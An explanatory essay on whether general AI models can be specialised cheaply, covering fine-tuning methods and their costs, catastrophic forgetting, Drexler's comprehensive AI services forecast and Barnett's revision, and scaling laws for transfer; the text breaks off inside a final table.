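# Can general AI systems be specialised cheaply enough to be powerful in practice?

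## What it means to specialise a general AI system, and what it costs

A general model is an AI model that has been trained on broad data, usually a very large body of text, images and code, and can do many kinds of task without further training. Developers call this broad first stage pre-training. Specialising a general model means changing it, or the software around it, so that it does one kind of work better or more cheaply than before. The result is a specialist. Engineers can also build a specialist the older way, by collecting data on a single task and training a model from scratch on that task alone. Hospitals have long bought software of this kind, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives predicting sepsis as a typical use.

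Pre-training a large model costs far more than training a small one on one task, but the developer pays once and every later user can build on the result. Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how much more work it takes to specialise the model. If a modest amount turns a good general model into a good radiology assistant or tax adviser, progress in general models soon leads to progress in those fields. If each field still needs large amounts of its own data and training, that progress spreads slowly, and whoever holds the data keeps much of the advantage.

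A hospital may want reliable answers to questions about its patients, such as whether a woman has ever reacted badly to a contrast dye, or whether anyone followed up the shadow on last year's scan. Without automation, a doctor has to read back through the notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) examines whether such a hospital needs a specialised language model (a model that reads and produces text). It explains that clinical notes are hard for language models because they are full of grammatical slips and undefined abbreviations. Medical knowledge alone does not solve this problem. In the paper's tests, a model trained largely on hospital notes scored ten points lower on the US medical licensing exam than one trained on published research, but did better on most measures of reading notes.

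### The methods, from lightest to heaviest

The cheapest method is to write instructions, and perhaps a few solved examples, into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This changes none of the model's parameters (the numbers set during training, also known as weights). The hospital pays staff to write and test the prompt, and then pays for a longer input on every run, since providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word.

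Retrieval adds a step in which software searches the hospital's records or guidelines for passages relevant to the question and puts them into the prompt. This supplies facts that were never in the training data, and staff can update them by replacing a document. The hospital has to build an index and keep it current, and the added passages make the inputs even longer. Retrieval does little to help a model that misreads the passages.

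Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples from one field, here perhaps several thousand questions with answers that clinicians have written or checked. The lightest common version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a weight matrix has d rows and d columns, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one d by r and the other r by d, and trains only those two. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the number of trainable parameters for that matrix falls from about 16.8 million to about 131,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported training 10,000 times fewer parameters and using a third of the memory.

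The saving in computation is smaller than those figures suggest. A training pass on a d-by-d matrix takes about d² multiplications to produce an output, another d² to carry the error backwards, and another d² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA avoids only the last part, and nearly all of it. The AI company Thinking Machines calculated in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA therefore needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. The bigger practical gain is in hardware. A server can also keep one base model in memory and attach a different small adapter for each customer. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once.

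Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Besides the weights themselves, the machines must store a correction for each weight and the running averages that guide the corrections, often at higher numerical precision. Thinking Machines estimated that this usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. Each specialist is also a complete copy of the model to store and serve. These extra resources often bring no improvement. In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when applied to every layer of the network, but fell behind once the dataset held more than the adapter could store. However, those supervised experiments measured prediction error, not behaviour in practical use. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weights with very different structure, so two specialists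 with equal scores are not necessarily interchangeable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the model generates several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the update shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gave a price of $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, a small reasoning model now close to retirement. The training hours were unlikely to be the main expense. Thinking Machines estimated that common reinforcement learning algorithms learn about one bit of information from each attempt, so 10,000 mathematics problems, tried 32 times each, supply some 320,000 bits. Even the smallest adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, which is ample room for that information.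 The method does need a great many attempts and a grader that someone trusts.

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem but not the answer to a question about a patient's history, and having clinicians grade answers by hand is expensive. According to VentureBeat, the early successes that OpenAI's customers reported often had clearly defined tasks, structured outputs and reliable scoring criteria. One of them, which Techzine also mentioned, was Ambience Healthcare's work on medical coding, where the output is a code from a fixed list. OpenAI had reason to promote these customers, and their results are little evidence of how well specialised systems would handle open-ended questions at the bedside.

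Continued pre-training, the method that needs the most computation, resumes the first stage of training on a large body of text from one field. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, did this for German medicine, partly because data protection rules push hospitals towards models small enough to run on their own machines. They filtered 428 million German web documents down to 7.3 million medical ones and used these to train a model of about 7 billion parameters for 64 hours on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). That is 4,096 GPU-hours, or about $8,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The model's average on German medical tests rose from 59 to 65 per cent. Nearly half of that gain may have had little to do with medicine, because training on the same amount of unfiltered German web text raised the average to 62 per cent.

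### Distillation, and what specialists forget

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, mainly to make each run cheaper. Doll and colleagues needed it for their filter because running a large language model on 428 million documents would have cost too much. They had Mixtral, a general model, label about 260,000 documents as medical or not, and had three people check 100 of the labels. Then they trained a classifier with 279 million parameters on those labels and ran it over the whole collection in about 400 GPU-hours. On held-out documents, about 95 per cent of those the classifier marked as medical had the same label from Mixtral, and the classifier found 80 per cent of those Mixtral had labelled medical. Both figures measure agreement with Mixtral, so they would not reveal any mistakes the classifier copied from it.

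Fine-tuning can weaken a model's older abilities, because adjusting the weights to fit new examples can overwrite the weights on which those abilities depend. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the general models from which they came. Scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. One specialist, which estimates the nutrients in a meal from a description, returned a figure for carbohydrate when given the input "Hello, world!". One general model recognised non-food inputs 99.6 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 10.7 per cent afterwards.

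That average is fairly high. Earlier studies tabulated in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found losses of roughly 2 to 10 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the tests Tang's team chose depend on following instructions, such as which format or language to use, and models seem to lose that ability before they lose factual knowledge. There is also evidence that fine-tuning masks old abilities more than it erases them, but either way a hospital has a problem if the tool answers a Turkish-speaking patient in English.

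Training only a small adapter does not prevent forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports substantial forgetting with LoRA adapters even when the trainable parameters make up less than 1 per cent of the model. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained under different settings, so that the result would not depend on one poor choice, and found that gains from supervised fine-tuning consistently came with substantial forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in two families of models. They attributed it to the fact that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which keeps the changes close to what the model already does. Reinforcement learning may be slower, however. In *Mechanistic origins of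 catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compared the two methods on one small model and a set of science questions, supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster but damaged more of the model's existing circuitry.

Developers can limit forgetting in several ways. Replay mixes some of the original training data into the specialised training, and *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how to fill gaps in that data with text generated by the unmodified model. The same report warns that forgetting can weaken a model's safety behaviour, which a test of clinical accuracy would probably miss. Doll's team averaged the specialised weights with the original ones. Tang and colleagues left the weights unchanged and passed the specialised model's answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. This kept 92 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94 per cent of the lost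 general ability, but every question requires running both models.

### Counting the cost

Let B be the cost of training the general model and N the number of different uses that share it. Let s be the cost of specialising it for one use, including data, expert labels, computing, engineering and testing. If the finished system runs Q times, and each run costs u (the inference cost), then that use costs

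B/N + s + Q·u

There are two alternatives to specialising a general model. Using the general model as it is avoids s, but may require a longer prompt or a larger model, which raises u. Training a specialist from scratch does not involve B, but it has its own full training cost. Its u is often very low because the model can be small.

The numbers in this example are invented. A general model costs $1 billion to train and serves 10,000 uses, so each use's share of the training cost is $100,000. Specialising the model for the hospital costs another $200,000, and each run then costs 1 cent, compared with 4 cents for the general model with long prompts. A specialist built from scratch costs $2 million to build and 0.2 cents per run. In this example, all three do the work equally well.

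| Runs over the system's life (invented figures) | General model as it is | Specialised general model | Specialist from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $140,000 | $310,000 | $2,002,000 |
| 10 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | $2,020,000 |
| 300 million | $12,100,000 | $3,300,000 | $2,600,000 |

Specialising starts to save money at about 6.7 million runs, and training from scratch becomes cheaper still at about 212 million. The number of uses matters just as much. If only 100 uses shared the general model, each would have to cover $10 million of its cost, and a specialist trained from scratch would be cheaper than both alternatives at ten million runs. When a hospital rents a model, the provider includes B/N in the price of each run, so adding it separately would count it twice. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters,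 pays none of B because someone else has already paid it.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compares the computation used to train a specialised model with the computation it saves in use. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running takes about two. A clinical model with 770 million parameters, trained from scratch on 38 billion tokens of notes (many of them repeats), did about as well as a general model with 3 billion parameters. Its training took 6 × 0.77 billion × 38 billion operations, and it saves 2 × (3 − 0.77) billion operations on every token it processes, so the savings match the training computation after about 40 billion tokens. The University of Florida's health system, with over 1,000 beds, produces some 15 billion tokens of notes a year. A single task that reads each note once would take about two and a half years to reach that total,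 and several tasks would reach it sooner. The calculation leaves out the general model's training, which is fair if its weights are already published, and it also leaves out staff and data labelling. Both models are very small by current standards.

### When a specialist is powerful in practice

A system is powerful in practice if it does valued work at least as well as the best available alternative, human or machine, at a cost someone will pay. This is much harder to achieve than a better test score. Researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models to support decisions in intensive care, but according to *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026), only a handful have been used in patient care, and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials.

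People who argue about specialising often run together three questions, and each calls for a different comparison.

To test whether specialising helps, a specialised model should be compared with the same general model given a good prompt and the right documents, because an untuned model with a careless prompt is too easy to beat. In medicine, the results differ by task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, found a large benefit from hospital data, while *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) suggests that well-tuned general models can manage without medical fine-tuning.

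Whether specialisation is cheap depends on how its total cost, s, compares with the money the specialised system saves or earns over all its runs. Even if the computing is cheap, specialisation can be expensive when clinicians must write ten thousand answers and then test the result.

A specialised model's lead may not last, because the next general model may match it without any extra work. A provider can also withdraw a specialised model that it rents out. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retirements, shows that it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. The o4-mini version on which it sold reinforcement fine-tuning dates from April 2025 and is due to shut down on 23 October 2026, so a hospital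 that tuned it will have had about eighteen months of use at most, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity. An open-weight model has no such shutdown date, though its owner may still want to start again from a better base. In the invented example, paying the $200,000 twice over ten million runs raises the specialised model's cost to $600,000, which is more than the cost of using the general model as it is.

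## The forecast of many narrow systems, and why it was revised

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI often pictured a single machine, an agent with its own goals that kept improving itself until it could outthink everybody. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered a different picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to develop much as other software had, into many systems that each did a bounded job, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or designing an aircraft. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

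Drexler wrote mainly about safety, but his forecast also matters for cost. If every job needs its own system, somebody has to pay to build each one.

### Drexler's services model

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. A system that designs aircraft might be a client of narrower systems that handle physics or technical drawing. No single system has to be able to do everything, because the collection as a whole has general ability as long as it includes services that develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, these development services design, train and test a new one. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

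Drexler's case for specialisation starts with human learning. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another, so people lose little by learning them separately. Drexler thought the same would hold for machines, and that merging the daily work of such fields into one system would bring little benefit. The AI of the time seemed to support his view. Networks that recognised faces were distinct from networks that classified images, and neither kind could play Go. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote. He also cited research in which transfer (the gain on one task from training on others) had proved difficult even among similar games. He therefore saw no reason to expect that one round of training would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving.

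Drexler's most interesting example was a translation system that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts specialised during training, though nobody had assigned them roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but weaker evidence for separate systems, because the experts were all parts of one model and were trained together.

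Drexler's report allowed that a system with a narrow job could have broad knowledge. He thought a translation system, for example, could benefit from knowing a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry. He also wanted systems to share components. A self-driving car trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but it could use a component that has learned about children on playgrounds.

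He also discussed sharing costs, but mainly among copies of one system. For example, if N self-driving cars pool their experience, the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. He gave much less attention to sharing one expensive round of training among a thousand different tasks. He came closest in a passage on matching tasks to services, where he remarked that a network trained for a similar task might be a good candidate for fine-tuning.

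### The argument over lumps

Some early critics saw the weakness, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, collected their objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his February 2019 response to the report. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that in deep learning, systems trained end to end had repeatedly done better than systems assembled from designed parts. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing, but thought a single general agent would later beat them at most tasks. Another critic whom Hanson quoted thought that if many services turned out to need similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient. A very similar argument changed the forecast four years later.

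Hanson sided with Drexler. He compared the question to one in economics, whether a firm should make something in-house or buy it. Making it in-house tends to be better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is one reason the giant monopolies Marx predicted did not take over every industry. Hanson expected AI systems of much larger scope to need more internal structure than those of 2019, and he thought people in the field were too ready to ignore the history of software and business.

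The comparison with firms is useful, but it doesn't settle the main question about cost. High fixed costs are a standard reason for an industry to have few producers, but in 2019 it was hard to know how high the fixed cost of a general model would be, or how many different tasks it could be spread over.

Hanson's word "lumpiness" can apply to innovation or to tasks. As Bergal (2019) explains in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, innovation is lumpy if AI advances through a few big improvements rather than many small, steady ones. Hanson expected many small ones. Tasks are lumpy if a great many of them naturally belong together in one system. Drexler's forecast depended on tasks forming only small groups.

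### Pricing GPT-3 against the specialists

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who studied the risks of AI, gave further reasons to expect specialised systems. He said it was often easier to build two systems that each did one task well than one that did both. For example, it was easier to make a program that played a single Atari game quite well than one that played all of them. He also saw specialisation as a broader pattern, since workers' skills become more specialised as an economy grows more complex, and larger organisms tend to have more specialised cells.

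The Atari example was direct evidence about the AI of the day, but the analogies are weaker. People specialise partly because every new doctor or engineer has to spend years learning, but Drexler himself had pointed out that copying a trained skill from one computer to another takes no more than a download. Nearly all the cells in a human body carry the same genome and descend from one fertilised egg, so their specialisation seems more like fine-tuning a general model than training each system from scratch.

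Soon afterwards, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed settling the matter for language by comparing costs. OpenAI had just published GPT-3, which did decently on a wide range of language tasks although it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. The GPT-3 paper listed the best existing system for each task it covered, so in principle someone could add up the cost of those systems and compare the total with the cost of GPT-3. If GPT-3 was cheaper across a representative set of tasks, the market would probably favour general systems for language.

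Suppose GPT-3 costs B to train, and the narrow systems for n tasks cost d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ. Suppose also that customers make Q requests in all, at an average cost per request of u on GPT-3 and v on the narrow systems. GPT-3 is then the cheaper choice when

B + Q·u < (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) + Q·v

Each extra task that GPT-3 can do without more training adds a development cost to the right-hand side but not to the left. Heavy use can have the opposite effect, as it did in the hospital example.

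The post added that people might choose GPT-3 even if it cost slightly more, for reasons the formula leaves out. A user can tell GPT-3 in plain English to translate a sentence into French, but would have to learn the commands of a dedicated translation service. The user can also ask GPT-3 to do something that nobody has built a narrow system to do.

The proposal was sensible but hard to carry out fairly. The comparison has to hold quality constant, and GPT-3 fell short of the best specialists on many tasks. Also, by 2020 many of the best specialist language systems were fine-tuned general models, so adding up their full costs would count the same pre-training several times.

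Garfinkel himself replied to the post with three counterarguments. The first was that data can be scarce. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so a developer who wants a system to write Shakespearean sonnets has to train it on a large body of English first and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. If there were a trillion of them, training on the sonnets alone would probably work best. Another comment gave a real example from machine translation, where languages with few training examples benefited from training on other languages.

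His other two reasons concerned how the systems would be used. First, an organisation may not know which tasks will come up, and one general system is more convenient if building, finding or switching to a narrow one is slow or expensive. Second, separate systems need coordinating, just as three people cooking a meal together spend some of their effort deciding who does what. Garfinkel thought a defender of Drexler's model would answer that automated research could eventually create and coordinate new systems on demand, but he was unsure whether to believe this.

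The point about sonnets has held up best. Garfinkel noted that it is compatible with developers training general systems and deploying narrow ones. A developer can use a general system to make a specialised one, though much of the earlier argument treated the two as alternatives.

### Barnett's revision

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett turned this into an argument about the whole economy in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He still accepted much of Drexler's report, but thought it had missed the importance of foundation models, his term for what I call general models. He did not much blame Drexler, since the report came out only months after fine-tuning had become popular for language models and shortly before GPT-2.

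Barnett first described how he had read Drexler's report, though he acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended that reading. In that reading, developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing as the task permits. Automation starts with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and spreads slowly to the most expensive. Eventually it reaches AI research, and progress speeds up.

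Training each system from scratch made some sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny. It makes very little sense if adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because every developer would pay to repeat much the same general learning. If developers fine-tune one general model instead, nearly all tasks share a large part of the cost of automation.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, whether translating, stacking boxes or driving. Companies would start with the most profitable task and wait for the economy to grow before they could afford the less profitable ones. Automating 1,000 tasks would cost $1,000 trillion. Now suppose that $999 billion buys a general model, and that adapting it to any task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion. The second costs $1 billion,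 and so does every task after it, which brings the bill for all 1,000 to

$999 billion + 1,000 × $1 billion = $1,999 billion

or about $2 trillion. In this world, Barnett argued, the economy goes very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. He called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

### How much depends on the split

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of $999 billion for the general model and $1 billion for each task. If the general model costs $500 billion and each task another $500 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but 1,000 tasks cost $500.5 trillion. Sharing the general model then only halves the total cost. After paying for it, a company must still decide whether to spend $500 billion on each task, so it will again begin with the most profitable tasks and put off the rest, rather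 than take them all on at once.

In general, if one task costs T in total and a fraction f of that is shared, then n tasks cost

T × (f + n × (1 − f))

Sharing costs across tasks makes training cheaper than separate training by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), however many tasks there are. If half the cost is shared, the limit is a factor of two. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tasks, with T at $1 trillion.

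| Shared cost | Further cost of each task | Total for 1,000 tasks | Saving over separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion | None |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $500.5 trillion | 2 times |
| $900 billion | $100 billion | $100.9 trillion | 10 times |
| $990 billion | $10 billion | $11.0 trillion | 91 times |
| $999 billion | $1 billion | $2.0 trillion | 500 times |

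Even 90 per cent sharing leaves a total 50 times higher than in Barnett's example. Whether that rules out a lump depends on what the tasks are worth. Once the general model exists, a task worth $50 billion to whoever automates it is worth automating only in the last two rows of the table.

Real tasks will also differ in how much they cost to specialise for. Suppose that, with the $999 billion model in place, 900 of the tasks cost $1 billion each and the other 100 cost $500 billion each, perhaps because they need robots or data that nobody has collected. The total is then about $52 trillion, and the 100 expensive tasks account for 96 per cent of it. Such an economy would automate the 900 cheap tasks together once the model was ready, as in Barnett's lump, and the other 100 gradually, as in Drexler's slow wave.

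Barnett supported the small second number mainly by saying that fine-tuning takes little computing. That is often true, but it leaves out the other things specialising requires. His example also treats work as a list of separate tasks that developers train systems to do one by one, an assumption that later critics dispute.

Barnett himself raised a further problem with the suddenness. His example has a single general model that either exists or does not, whereas real models differ by degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. He expected generality to keep increasing smoothly as developers used more computing, with no critical size at which it appears. If a $100 billion model can be adapted to the easiest hundred tasks, a $300 billion model to the next few hundred, and so on, sharing each model across many tasks still saves a great deal of money, but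 AI becomes able to do the tasks in stages.

The issue is then how fast the stages follow one another. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute (100,000 to 10 billion times as much) than one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. At the low end, he expected a fast transition. Part of this very wide range is also consistent with Hanson's trickle.

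In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* Hanson argued that one large research gain, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should not much change anyone's estimate of how AI progress is distributed between large and small gains, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates about earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. By that standard, a series of models that each improve somewhat on the last is weak evidence against his view of how progress is distributed, but it is much stronger evidence against the idea that each task needs its own system.

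### Why specialists survive, and who makes them

Barnett still expected plenty of specialised AI, because of inference cost. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model for a task, compressing it as far as the task allows makes it cheaper to run. A model far smaller than one that could run a company can probably translate acceptably. But a model doing a chief executive's job may benefit so much from broad ability that narrowing it would be a false economy. So the degree of specialisation should vary with the job.

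He made a bolder claim about firms. Training the best general model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and he thought a company with about a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have practically no market share. Most important AI systems would then be modified versions of a few base models. A fault in one base model could appear in systems across the economy, but having few developers might make AI easier to control.

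Even if only a few companies train general models, others may specialise them. Outsiders can adapt an open-weight model, and adapting even a closed one requires somebody who understands the work it will do. One commenter on Barnett's post asked who would do this for ten thousand different uses. An AI company would have to be enormous to do it all. If other businesses did it, much of Drexler's varied economy would return, but it would be built on general models.

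Drexler's report describes automated research as compatible with either strong or weak centralisation, so he had not predicted that many firms would share the development of AI. Another commenter remembered him saying that he could easily imagine the whole system of services on one floor of a DeepMind building. Barnett agreed that Drexler's original model allowed for concentration, and said that general AI models had made it nearly certain.

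Other commenters disputed how far general models would get. One called GPT broad but shallow, and expected many fields to need independently developed tools. Another thought technical debt, the accumulated cost of maintaining and updating a system, would be the main obstacle to general models consistently beating newly trained specialists, citing people who avoided ChatGPT because its training data ended in 2021. Retrieval has since addressed much of that complaint, but upkeep is a real cost, and Barnett's arithmetic doesn't include it.

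Some readers thought Barnett had conceded too little. One argued that the field could have developed into Drexler's world of interchangeable parts but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. Every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, so it was far more unified than a reader of the 2019 report would have expected. Barnett granted that GPT-4 was very general and not very modular, but pointed out that it was still a bounded service that answered requests, as Drexler had described, and that pressure to specialise could still produce many distinct systems from it.

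Neither Drexler nor Hanson seems to have answered Barnett directly, but Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and conceded much on this subject. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and he acknowledged that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many different services. He also accepted that they weakened, though not decisively, his earlier argument that putting so many abilities into one system would be too complicated. He still expected developers to adapt these models to particular roles, because doing so made them better at the job, cheaper and more reliable, and he now thought that general ability made specialising easier.

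So he mostly agrees with Barnett about how developers will make specialists, but how much each one will cost remains unsettled. Barnett's $1 billion figure was an illustration, and in 2024 he tried to measure how much general training carries over to a new task.

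## Experiments on how much general training transfers

Three years before Barnett's measurements, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) expressed the benefit of general training as an amount of data. Both studies used loss to measure how well models performed. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a fall of 0.1 means the model gives the right token about 10 per cent more probability on average. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power.

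### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez's team, at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models trained only on Python. Others first trained on 24 billion characters of English web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, and the team then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, the team calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the English training, and called this amount the effective data transferred. In the example they plotted, they fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps 7,500 lines. The English training lowered its loss as much as roughly 1,000 times that amount of additional Python would have.

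When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Ten times more Python therefore multiplies D_T by 10^0.18, or about 1.5, while a model ten times larger multiplies it by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Making the model ten times larger thus has about the same effect as using a hundred times more Python, which multiplies D_T by about 2.3.

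That exchange rate is encouraging for cheap specialisation, because somebody else usually pays for the larger general model. But pre-training multiplies the task data by less as the amount of task data grows. For the model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives a multiplier of about 475 at 300,000 characters of Python and about 72 at 3 million. The first figure is only about half the 1,000 in the plotted example, so the formula is a rough guide to any single run. When Python was scarce, adding parameters soon stopped improving models trained on Python alone, but it kept improving pre-trained models.

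The team also tried general training on data closer to the task, half English text and half code in other programming languages such as C and Java. This raised k elevenfold but lowered α to 0.096, so the advantage over English alone narrows as the amount of Python data grows. The two fits imply that it is less than fourfold at 300,000 characters of Python. The researchers had guessed that the other languages would help more, and they concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on similar languages.

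English web text contains a little Python, which could have inflated the results. The larger models performed as if the English collection had been 0.3 per cent Python, so the team mixed in that much Python to test this. If stray Python had accounted for the whole benefit, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. It grew by a factor of 4.5 instead, which means the original text held much less than 0.3 per cent Python and most of the benefit came from English.

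### When pre-training gets in the way

English training hurt the smallest models when there was plenty of Python to train on. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, million-parameter models trained from scratch did better than those trained on English first and then fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if the English training had made the weights too hard to change. They had used training settings designed for English and made few attempts to tune them, so better settings might have solved the problem. They also thought large models might behave differently.

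Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies that had trained for longer were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. It performed at the level of a copy with half as much pre-training.

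The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models that they had trained themselves. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning with constant settings also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Pre-training thus improves a model while making it more fragile, and past some point the growing fragility outweighs the improvement. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point but also limits how much the model can learn about its new task.

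This could matter because developers often train small models for a very long time so that they perform well while staying cheap to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, while a well-known rule for using computing power efficiently is about 20. A general model that is cheaper to run might therefore be harder to specialise. But the losses found so far are small, and Springer and colleagues found none in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

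### Barnett's transfer gap

Hernandez's formula describes how transfer depends on the size of the model, but not on how long it has trained. It also covers only one pair of subjects. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, held the size fixed and varied the length of pre-training, the amount of task data and the subject. He used a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for image models:

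L(p, f) = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new task, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the number of examples used for fine-tuning. The term A × p^−α is the part of the loss that more general training can remove, and it shrinks towards zero as p grows, at a rate set by α. G is the transfer gap, which stays the same however long pre-training lasts. Both terms are multiplied by f^−β, so more task data reduces them both. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited task data, because no text is fully predictable.

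With infinite pre-training, the loss would be G × f^−β + E. If G is large, a developer cannot escape collecting task data by buying a better-trained general model. If G is close to zero, pre-training can do most of the work. (The letters α and β here have nothing to do with those in Hernandez's formula.)

Barnett took 15 saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. He fine-tuned each copy on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, which made 750 runs, and continued each run until the model stopped improving on held-out text. One dataset was a fictional encyclopedia of people in an invented fantasy world, which GPT-3.5 had written for the purpose, so that Pythia could not have seen it. The others were recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook for ecologists, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and the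 genome of a house cat. The fits were:

| Dataset | A | G (transfer gap) | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

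The speed at which general training helps, α, varies little between subjects, but the transfer gap varies widely. The encyclopedia's gap is about 15 times that of the mathematics papers. This makes sense, because training on a lot of mathematics prepares a model well for more of it, but training on text about the real world can't teach it the history of an invented one.

### What another doubling would buy

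Barnett's constants can be used to compare two ways of improving a specialist, more pre-training and more task examples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples of the task and a model at Pythia's last checkpoint (143,000 steps). The next table gives the fall in loss from doubling pre-training, from doubling the examples, and from continuing pre-training forever with the same 1,000 examples. These figures are calculated from Barnett's rounded constants and are not results he published.

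| Dataset | Double the pre-training | Double the task data | Infinite pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 0.0083 | 0.0915 | 0.0210 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.0109 | 0.0055 | 0.0268 |
| Statistics textbook | 0.0153 | 0.0493 | 0.0435 |
| Enron emails | 0.0148 | 0.0252 | 0.0428 |
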